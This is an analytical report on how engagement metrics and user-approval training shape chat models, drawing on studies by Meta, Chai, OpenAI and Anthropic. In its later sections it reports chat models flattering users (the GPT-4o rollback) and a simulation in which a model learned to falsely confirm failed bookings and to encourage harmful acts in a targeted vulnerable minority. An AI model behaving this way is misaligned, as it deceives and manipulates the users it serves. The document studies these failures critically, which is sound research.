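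Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking follows what people do rather than what they say they want. The evidence supports this well for political tweets but less strongly for tweets as a whole, because people spent more time on the ranked selection and also liked it slightly more than the newest-first one. Newest-first order is easy to improve on because it ignores people's tastes, and a ranking based on what they wanted should have done much better. The gain in approval is therefore small for a system that predicts ten kinds of engagement.

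The researchers also ranked the roughly twenty tweets by each person's answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. There were only about twenty tweets to rank, half of them picked for engagement, so the test can't show what a whole platform ranked this way would look like. But it suggests that giving users what they say they want may not be good for other people.

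### Why the answers differ

The studies use different ideas of benefit, and they also compare the product with different alternatives.

| Evidence | Idea of benefit | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment to leave alone | What people choose when money is at stake | Being without the product while others keep it |
| Mood after leaving | How people say they have felt | Whatever they do instead, often another app |
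| Limits set in advance | Considered preference about one's own use | The same product, used less |
| Payment for everyone to leave | Considered preference about the product's existence | Nobody nearby having it |
| Ratings of tweets | What people say they want to see | A feed in a different order |

One student could give all these answers without contradicting herself. She wants $47 to stay off Instagram because her friends make their evening plans on it. She limits herself to fifty minutes because she usually spends an hour there. When she does leave, she feels slightly calmer but misses a birthday, and she would happily give it up if her friends did too. Each answer is useful for a different decision, so it is a mistake to ask which one is Instagram's real value to her. A regulator considering a ban needs to know what happens if everyone leaves. A company choosing between two versions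 of a feed needs to know the value of the extra minutes, and the product's total value is almost irrelevant to that choice.

Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones, which would help with the company's decision. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would prefer not to have it when choosing in advance. A merely engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time in future. Suppose two features each raise average use from 60 to 70 minutes a day, and users choose the next day's limit every morning. If the chosen limit rises from 60 to 70 minutes with one feature and falls to 50 with the other, the company has good evidence that only the first gives users time they want.

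This test also has a weakness. Someone who expects to stop after half an hour may see no need for a limit, and participants in the 2020 experiment consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones. Allcott and colleagues say more research on the distinction would be useful for policy and litigation.

### How far the results apply to other software

People also place a high value on digital services other than social media. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' ranking, Google Search came first, ahead of meeting friends in person, and Google Maps ranked above TikTok and Instagram. People can get a lot from a map in two minutes, so time spent is a poor way to compare the value of different products. However, the ranking covers Facebook users, many of whom may not use TikTok, so it doesn't show how much TikTok's own users value it.

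The trap should appear only where people lose something by not using a product while others use it, and the result for maps supports this. Group chats and multiplayer games could be examples, but the trap is unlikely to matter much for a tax program or a solo language course.

Self-control problems could affect a wider range of software, since they don't require other users. The 2020 experiment included YouTube and web browsers, and a streaming service with autoplay has much in common with YouTube. But the 31% is an average for six kinds of app and shouldn't be applied to any other product. The experiment also didn't include anyone under 18. Teenagers may find it harder to stop, but they may also get more from talking to friends online.

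Most people use chat assistants alone, so the trap probably matters less there, at least while nobody feels left out for not having one. The other findings are harder to apply to assistants, because a feed selects posts that other people wrote, while an assistant writes its replies for one user and can change what she believes or decides. It may therefore affect her decisions rather than her screen time or mood, and none of these experiments measured those decisions. Researchers have begun separate trials of chat models, including one of models that encourage users to form a relationship with them.

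## How a chat model is trained to raise engagement

Chai Research made an early attempt to make a chat model keep people talking. Its companion app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe training a small reward model to predict whether a user would send another message after a given reply. At each turn the chat model wrote four replies, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. In A/B tests, this kind of selection lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

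Chai's app also has a button for requesting a different reply, so the researchers trained a second reward model to predict whether the user would accept a reply without pressing the button, and a third to predict both events. They tested all three against the unaided chat model on new users for thirty days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
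| --- | --- | --- |
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training on whether people kept chatting gave the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The margins of error on retention are about plus or minus 4.5 points, so the difference in retention is probably not due to chance. This is likely partly because people also send another message to correct a confused chatbot, much as Bing's users searched again when a bug gave them poor results. Pressing the button is a clearer sign of a bad reply. But Chai measured only use, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the people who came back were better off.

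### Meta's training cycle

Meta lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company built 15 versions of the model behind these characters between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from its Llama 3.1 model. The stated goal was to improve engagement. An A/B test can show that one version gets more use than another, but not which of the model's 70 billion numbers to adjust. Meta therefore trains reward models to stand in for engagement, and repeats the following cycle for each version.

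Meta first samples recent conversations. Software filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and adjusts the mix. For example, at least 10% of the sample must be first turns of conversations, and no single character can supply more than 3%.

Annotators then read a character's description and the conversation so far, and rank two possible next replies by how engaging they are. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some of the poor replies. Meta discards pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't just learn to give higher scores to longer replies or replies with more emojis.

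The reward model learns to predict these rankings, but people often disagree about what is engaging. In one test, three annotators judged every pair. The main type of reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator about 59% of the time, and training barely changed that. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised its accuracy from 67% to about 71%.

Next, Meta uses the reward model to train the chat model. Several candidate models write replies to the sampled conversations, and the chat model learns to imitate the highest-scoring ones. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the chat model writes only the last reply in each fixed conversation, so the training never simulates what the user would do next.

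The choice of training conversations strongly affects engagement. Training on conversations with the latest model produced 10.6% more depth, one of Meta's two engagement measures, than training on conversations with older versions. Meta considered using the lowest-scoring conversations, but these would have included four times too many role-play and romantic ones. It instead chose conversations where the scores of possible replies varied most.

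Finally, Meta usually gives the new version to a random 10% of users and compares them for seven days with another 10% who keep the current one.

### Breadth and depth

Meta judges the test by two metrics. Breadth is the average share of the test's days on which a user in the group was active. Depth is the average total activity, such as messages sent, among users in the group who had any.

breadth = sum of all *Y*(*i*, *d*) / (*n* × *D*)

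depth = sum of all *S*(*i*) / sum of all *A*(*i*)

Depth is hard to interpret without breadth, because it can rise when casual users leave. Suppose a group has 100 users. Over seven days, 40 regulars are active on five days and send 50 messages each, 20 casual users are active on one day and send five each, and the rest do nothing. Breadth is 220/700, or 31%, and depth is 2,100/60, or 35 messages per active user. If a new version drives away the casual users before they send anything, breadth falls to 29% but depth rises 43%, to 50, although nobody has written more.

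### Results of the eight public versions

Meta tested the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards. In the table, "n.s." means the change was not statistically significant. The win rate is how often the reward model rated the new version's reply above the old version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
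| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.38% (n.s.) | +3.5% (n.s.) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% (n.s.) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (n.s.) | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (n.s.) | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. That is true of each metric separately, but the exception was version 12 for depth and version 8 for breadth. Four versions made significant gains on both. Some of the improvement came from a new feature, picture generation, rather than better conversation. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and version 10 began sending them without being asked.

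The gains in depth are large, but each test lasted only a week, and people may write more to a character just because it has started behaving differently. In Facebook's two-year holdout, an early gain in activity turned into a loss, which is a reason for caution about the same company's seven-day results.

### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user conversations, at 70.7%, yet depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The reward model is a rough guide to what annotators prefer. Even a later reward model matched their choices only about 75% of the time in recorded conversations and 65% in live ones. If training pushes the chat model hard enough towards high scores, it will learn to produce replies that the reward model overrates, and these will raise the win rate.

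Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats 65% as the limit. The researchers write that versions 13 to 15 kept to this, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning, though eight versions are too few to establish a rule. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14.

Meta could detect this failure because it measured engagement separately from the reward, but it had no similar check on engagement itself. If a version had raised use by making characters harder to leave, the win rate and both engagement metrics could all have risen, and Meta would have counted it as a success.

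### The "continue" signal

Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and others predicted emoji reactions or written feedback. The ten-minute measure counts a muddled reply as a success if the user asks what it meant, and a good recipe as a failure if the user goes off to cook without answering in time.

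Nie and colleagues found these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Positive signals are more common in some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, so a model can predict them from the kind of conversation alone, regardless of the reply. The models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages. Meta therefore used only the "continue" and thumbs-up predictions, and only as extra scores when choosing which replies the chat model should imitate.

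This limits the signal's direct influence, but the main reward may favour similar replies. In a small study, the "continue" predictions correlated strongly with scores from the reward model trained on annotators' rankings. Meta had asked those annotators which reply was more engaging, and it then judged each finished version of the chat model by how much people used it.

### What users gained, and what Meta didn't measure

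Users would probably want some of the changes. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% in conversations where testers mildly provoked the model. On a broader set of conversations it fell less, from about 27% to 16% across all the versions. Needless refusals in internal conversations fell from 19.6% to 14.6%. On a difficult test set, the rate at which the model failed to answer in the user's language fell from 75% to 1.5%. This failure was a particular problem for Hindi speakers.

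These improvements matter to someone who has written a shy detective and doesn't want him to become a cheerful assistant halfway through the story. They also support treating engagement as a sign of value, since fixing such faults should make people use the product more. But Version 7 did worse on a hard mathematics test, scoring 50.5% compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from, though few people ask fictional characters for help with mathematics.

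Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on entertainment, social connections and well-being, but they report no measure of users' well-being. The 19.4% rise in depth could come from lonely people who found good company as well as from lonely people who put off calling a friend. Meta already assigns people to versions at random, so some weeks later it could ask a few thousand in each group how they were feeling and whether they were glad they had spent the time.

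### Longer conversations without clearly higher sales

A shopping assistant has a clearer purpose than a companion, so its results are easier to check. Jarboui and Memari (2025), in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy*, tested one at Gorgias, a company whose AI agent answers shoppers for thousands of online brands. At each turn the assistant either recommends a product or asks a clarifying question. The right choice depends on the shop. "Nails" is a vague request in a shop with hundreds of nail products but a precise one in a beauty shop with three.

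The new version searches the shop's catalogue and takes the *k* most relevant products, usually 50. It converts their relevance scores into shares *p* that add up to 1, then calculates how evenly the shares are spread:

broadness = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

The result is 1 if every product is equally relevant and close to 0 if one stands out. For example, four products with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.12. The assistant asks a question if the result is above a threshold and recommends a product if it is below. Shops can choose between "educational", "balanced" and "pushy" settings.

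In an A/B test, conversations were longer with the new version than with the old one. Purchases rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Jarboui and Memari give neither the number of shoppers nor the size of either effect, so sales may have risen by a worthwhile amount that the test was too small to detect.

They consider the longer conversations more engaging because the assistant gathered information instead of pushing products. That may be right, but asking more questions almost automatically makes a conversation longer. Two extra questions help a shopper who would otherwise have bought the wrong nail varnish, but they only delay someone who would have bought the same bottle anyway. Gorgias could tell these cases apart by recording how long people took to find a suitable product and how often they returned it.

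### What OpenAI says it optimises

Chai and Meta present engagement as their goal, but OpenAI describes a different aim for its general assistant. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This aim suits a tool better than Meta's depth metric, under which a quick answer would count as a loss.

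OpenAI also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is the revealed-preference argument for retention, with the same weakness, since people may also return out of habit. OpenAI did not explain how it measures whether people did what they came for. Return visits are much easier to count, so they may have more influence on what its teams build.

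In the same post, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The example reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither is a clear way for a person to say they want to stop, so the clicks would be poor evidence of whether people wanted to continue.

### How advertising changes the incentive

ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers now carry ads, which OpenAI initially planned to put at the bottom of answers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, free users can avoid the ads without paying if they accept fewer free messages a day.

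If advertisers pay each time someone sees an ad, every extra answer is another chance to earn money. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that one offer to buyers in March priced a thousand views as low as $15, or 1.5 cents each. If advertisers pay by the click, a shopper who clicks after the second answer is worth as much as one who clicks after the twentieth. OpenAI reported that by August 2026 most campaigns used bids based on clicks or outcomes. Such bids weaken the incentive to prolong a conversation and fit OpenAI's pledge not to optimise for time spent.

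The incentive to bring people back remains, because more conversations create more opportunities for clicks. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Payment by results also makes conversations about things to buy more valuable than conversations about, say, a poem. OpenAI says in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* that it wants its systems to be accountable to "real outcomes". For an advertiser, an outcome is typically a purchase or a sign-up, which the user may or may not be glad of.

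OpenAI says that ads never influence ChatGPT's answers, but its ad system uses the current conversation and advertisers' hints about relevant topics to choose which ads to show (OpenAI, *Ads in ChatGPT*). Outsiders could partly test OpenAI's claim by checking whether ChatGPT recommends companies more often after they start advertising on it, compared with similar companies that don't.

### Agents that act without being asked

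Messages and minutes are even less informative for agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to Plus subscribers in December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that finds that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user might gain $300 from a single tap, but an agent that sent ten pointless suggestions a day would probably get more taps.

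Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a similar agent that helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas without being asked. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that, weeks after launch, more than 3 million people a week were giving it at least one prompt and more than 4 million were using it "in some way". About a quarter of the larger group therefore gave it no prompts in a given week. Some may have been reading useful updates, and others may only have opened a notification to dismiss it.

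Retention also becomes ambiguous. Suppose someone asks an agent to watch her bills and then doesn't open the app for two months. She may have forgotten the agent, or it may be doing what she wanted. Under Duolingo's growth model, she would count as dormant either way. If she has connected her email, calendar and bank to the agent, she may also stay because moving everything to a rival would take an afternoon.

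How a company is paid affects which kinds of help it has reason to offer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Dots compute-intensive (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Under a fixed subscription, each unprompted task costs OpenAI money, which gives it some reason to avoid pointless ones. Mark Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). This fee would reward Meta when Muse helps someone find good boots, but not when it tells them their old pair can be mended.

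Counting completed tasks would be better than counting messages, but an agent can complete tasks that nobody needed. The share of suggestions that people approve is more informative, as long as people read the suggestions before approving them. A company could learn more by switching off unprompted suggestions for a random group of users. After three months, it could compare that group with the other users on how much they had spent, how many purchases they had returned, and how many of them wanted the suggestions on.

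## How training on user approval produces sycophancy

Most people like being told they are right. A chat model trained on their approval may therefore learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

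GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI gave its version of events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymous.

OpenAI began measuring use closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience-measurement company. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

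For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and picked a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, users preferred the replies of a version known as HH and, according to four unnamed employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says only that the people who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI's staff also talk to each new model before launch, which the company calls a "vibe check". HH felt off to the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, according to one unnamed member. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI agrees that some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, so it is unclear how specific the warning was.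 OpenAI says it had to choose between the testers' subjective doubts and the good test results, and chose the results.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model was also validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

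The people who complained were not a random sample of users. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports that average approval or return visits fell after the release, so HH may still have been ahead on both when OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI replaced it with the version from late March, which was sycophantic too. That version was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman said had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to the Times, OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

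### How the thumbs-up signal tipped the balance

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

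An example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the primary reward scores a candid reply 2 points higher than a flattering one. A reward trained on thumbs-up ratings scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the thumbs-up reward makes up a share *w* of the total, the candid reply leads by:

2(1 − *w*) − 3*w* = 2 − 5*w*

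With *w* at 20%, the candid reply still leads by 1 point. Suppose another change, such as newer training data, cuts its lead on the primary reward from 2 points to 0.5. Without the thumbs-up reward, the candid reply still wins, so a team that tested each change alone would find nothing wrong. With both changes, the candid reply's lead is 0.5 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2, or −0.2, and training favours flattery.

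Thumbs ratings are still useful. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The ratings are less informative when a reply is pleasant but mistaken, because the user may not notice the mistake.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let testers' doubts block a release even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic had been able to test for sycophancy since 2022. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later find out that the advice was bad, but if ChatGPT wrongly convinces a user that a quarrel was all her sister's fault, she may be just as satisfied six months later.

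According to the Times, OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". The HH model makes it harder to defend OpenAI's view that return visits show ChatGPT is useful, because return visits apparently rose with HH, which OpenAI came to regard as a mistake.

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Two months later Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal meant judging the product partly by return visits, a measure that had favoured HH in April, although OpenAI could also have pursued the goal by making ChatGPT more accurate or faster.

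### Models that learned which users to manipulate

OpenAI's ratings came from real people, so outsiders can't rerun the training with different users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users instead. They had a small Llama model that already had safety training talk to users played by another language model, which also rated the conversations. They then trained the Llama model on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

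In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them.

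Not all real users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% did. Background text described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target the 2% when the text distinguished them in some other way.

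Suppose susceptible users approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 20% of careful ones, while other users approve of 10% of encouraging replies and 80% of careful ones. A model then gets the most approval by giving encouraging replies to susceptible users and careful replies to everyone else.

| Strategy | Overall approval |
| --- | --- |
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Advise everyone carefully | 78.8% |
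| Encourage the susceptible 2% and advise the rest carefully | 80.2% |

A company that looked only at average approval would see a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy might not reveal the problem either. On those that Williams and colleagues ran, the model scored about the same before and after it learned to target the 2%. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model began talking people out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

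The simulations are good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to find and exploit a flaw in users' feedback, even a rare one. They can't show how common the flaw is among real people, because the researchers wrote it into the simulated users. Real users' messages may also reveal less about them than a description of their character would. Most of these models had user approval as their only reward, whereas OpenAI combined it with several others. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training on real graders' judgements had similar effects in lower-stakes tasks.

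Graders should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the person grading it. From graders, such as those who rank replies for Meta's AI characters, it can learn only what pleases graders in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and a memory feature stores that information for later. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

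### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how common sycophancy is and how it affects people who ask for advice. They first gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. In the final version, published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

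The preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined being in one of the conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The table shows the difference sycophancy made.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
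| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

A company that ran this as an A/B test would have launched the sycophantic version. The *Science* paper added a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants. In this experiment, some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI thought less of it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

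For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think that the participants should have apologised. In the real conflicts, nobody had heard the other side, so some participants may have been right, and a model that dissuaded them from an unnecessary apology would have helped them. The experiments also measured what people intended to do rather than what they later did.

The comparison model disapproved of what people had done, so part of the gap could come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say participants often took neutral replies as approval.

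Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral model did. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that criticism from their comparison model accounted for some of the effect they found.

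Their main experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic model felt better after each conversation than those with a neutral one, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their general well-being was no different. When another 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging models without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Cheng and a co-author from the earlier study also worked on this one, so it isn't an independent replication.

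Some of the same researchers then tested whether a warning would help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model. A banner saying that the model might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it and their intention to return, but had no detectable effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to make amends. All the effects were small, however, and the margins of error are wide enough that the banner may have changed people's judgement about as much as it changed their trust. If the researchers are right that the banner didn't reduce the model's influence, intention to return can fall without the advice becoming less harmful, just as it can rise when the advice gets worse.

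### How users rated conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, rather than conversations arranged for an experiment. To protect privacy, other Claude models read and classified them. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for three things that could leave someone "disempowered": acquiring false beliefs, handing over moral judgements to Claude, and handing over personal decisions to it.

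Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. False beliefs most often came from Claude validating what users already suspected rather than inventing things.

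To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of positive ratings for conversations of this kind with the average for the whole sample.

| Type of problem | Conversations with a moderate or severe risk | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
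| --- | --- | --- |
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements handed over | Above average | Well below average |
| Personal decisions handed over | Above average | Well below average |

Ratings were lower where people appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written and then regretting it, but not where people had adopted a false belief. Most people in the latter group showed no sign of doubting the belief. The low ratings are also less informative than they seem, because the researchers often identified the second and third problems from expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly.

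The study also covers only one assistant, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have been approving of something other than the risky part. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision later and never told Claude. Their classifiers also made mistakes. The results show that users can approve of conversations that carry these risks, but not that the risks caused the approval.

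Training on such ratings directly would probably make the problem worse, but companies can filter them through a reward model built for broader aims. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite the three problems, then selected the reply the reward model scored highest. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked at random, so the reward model neither worsened nor corrected the problem on these prompts.

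### When affirmation helps

Many users like the affirmation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *AI Sycophancy*, analysed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Using lists of keywords, they roughly estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and 9.5% expressed serious concern. Those who valued it included people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. One credited ChatGPT with helping her realise that she was in a violent relationship. The researchers conclude that developers should adapt sycophancy to the situation instead of eliminating it.

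These accounts come from people who chose to post, and they can't show whether an equally kind but franker assistant would have helped more. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from agreement, and a warm tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A model can therefore probably comfort someone after a quarrel without endorsing what they did. Agreeing with the woman in the violent relationship may not have been sycophantic, because agreeing with someone who is right is accurate. A thumbs-up from her looks the same as one from someone who wrongly believes their partner is abusive.

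It is also hard to say how much agreement is too much. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng accepts that the experiments by Cheng and colleagues show cause and effect, but raises questions about how to interpret them. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes the letter's warning that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic and less usable, and its point that humans are likely to be sycophantic too. A friend would probably judge someone more gently than strangers on a Reddit forum do. In a reply with the same title, Cheng and colleagues grant that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. That makes the 49% figure uncertain, but doesn't affect the experiments, which compared two versions of a model.

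### Sycophancy rates in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in ordinary use in March and April 2026. Users asked what they should do about something in their own lives in roughly 38,000 of about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user. An automatic grader judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under challenge, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these personal guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

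Anthropic's 9% and the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found come from different kinds of samples, so the gap doesn't mean that models have improved fivefold. Cheng and colleagues used only posts from people whom a forum had judged to be in the wrong, so every endorsement counted as a failure. Anthropic's sample included many people with sensible plans, whom Claude could support without flattering them. Anthropic also chose the definition and used its own model as the grader.

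Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back most often when discussing relationships. Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship conversations for training its next models. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

In relationship conversations, the resulting model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic measured this by having the new model continue real conversations in which earlier models had already been sycophantic. The test is demanding, but it doesn't show that the everyday rate fell from 25% to about 12%. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because much else had changed between the two models.

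Training Claude on Anthropic's principles instead of users' approval removes the direct reward for pleasing people. It also means that Anthropic decides when Claude should stand firm in a disagreement with a user about the user's partner. The user has probably left things out, but knows the partner and may still be right.

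## Farewell messages, attachment and long conversations

Agreeing with people is one way to keep them using a chat product. A company can also make its chatbot harder to leave through how it replies to a goodbye or how much it behaves like a friend.

### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, whereas they close a video feed without announcing it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections of chat records. The share was higher in longer conversations and sometimes passed 50%. A goodbye is therefore a signal the software can use to detect that someone, often a heavily involved user, is about to leave.

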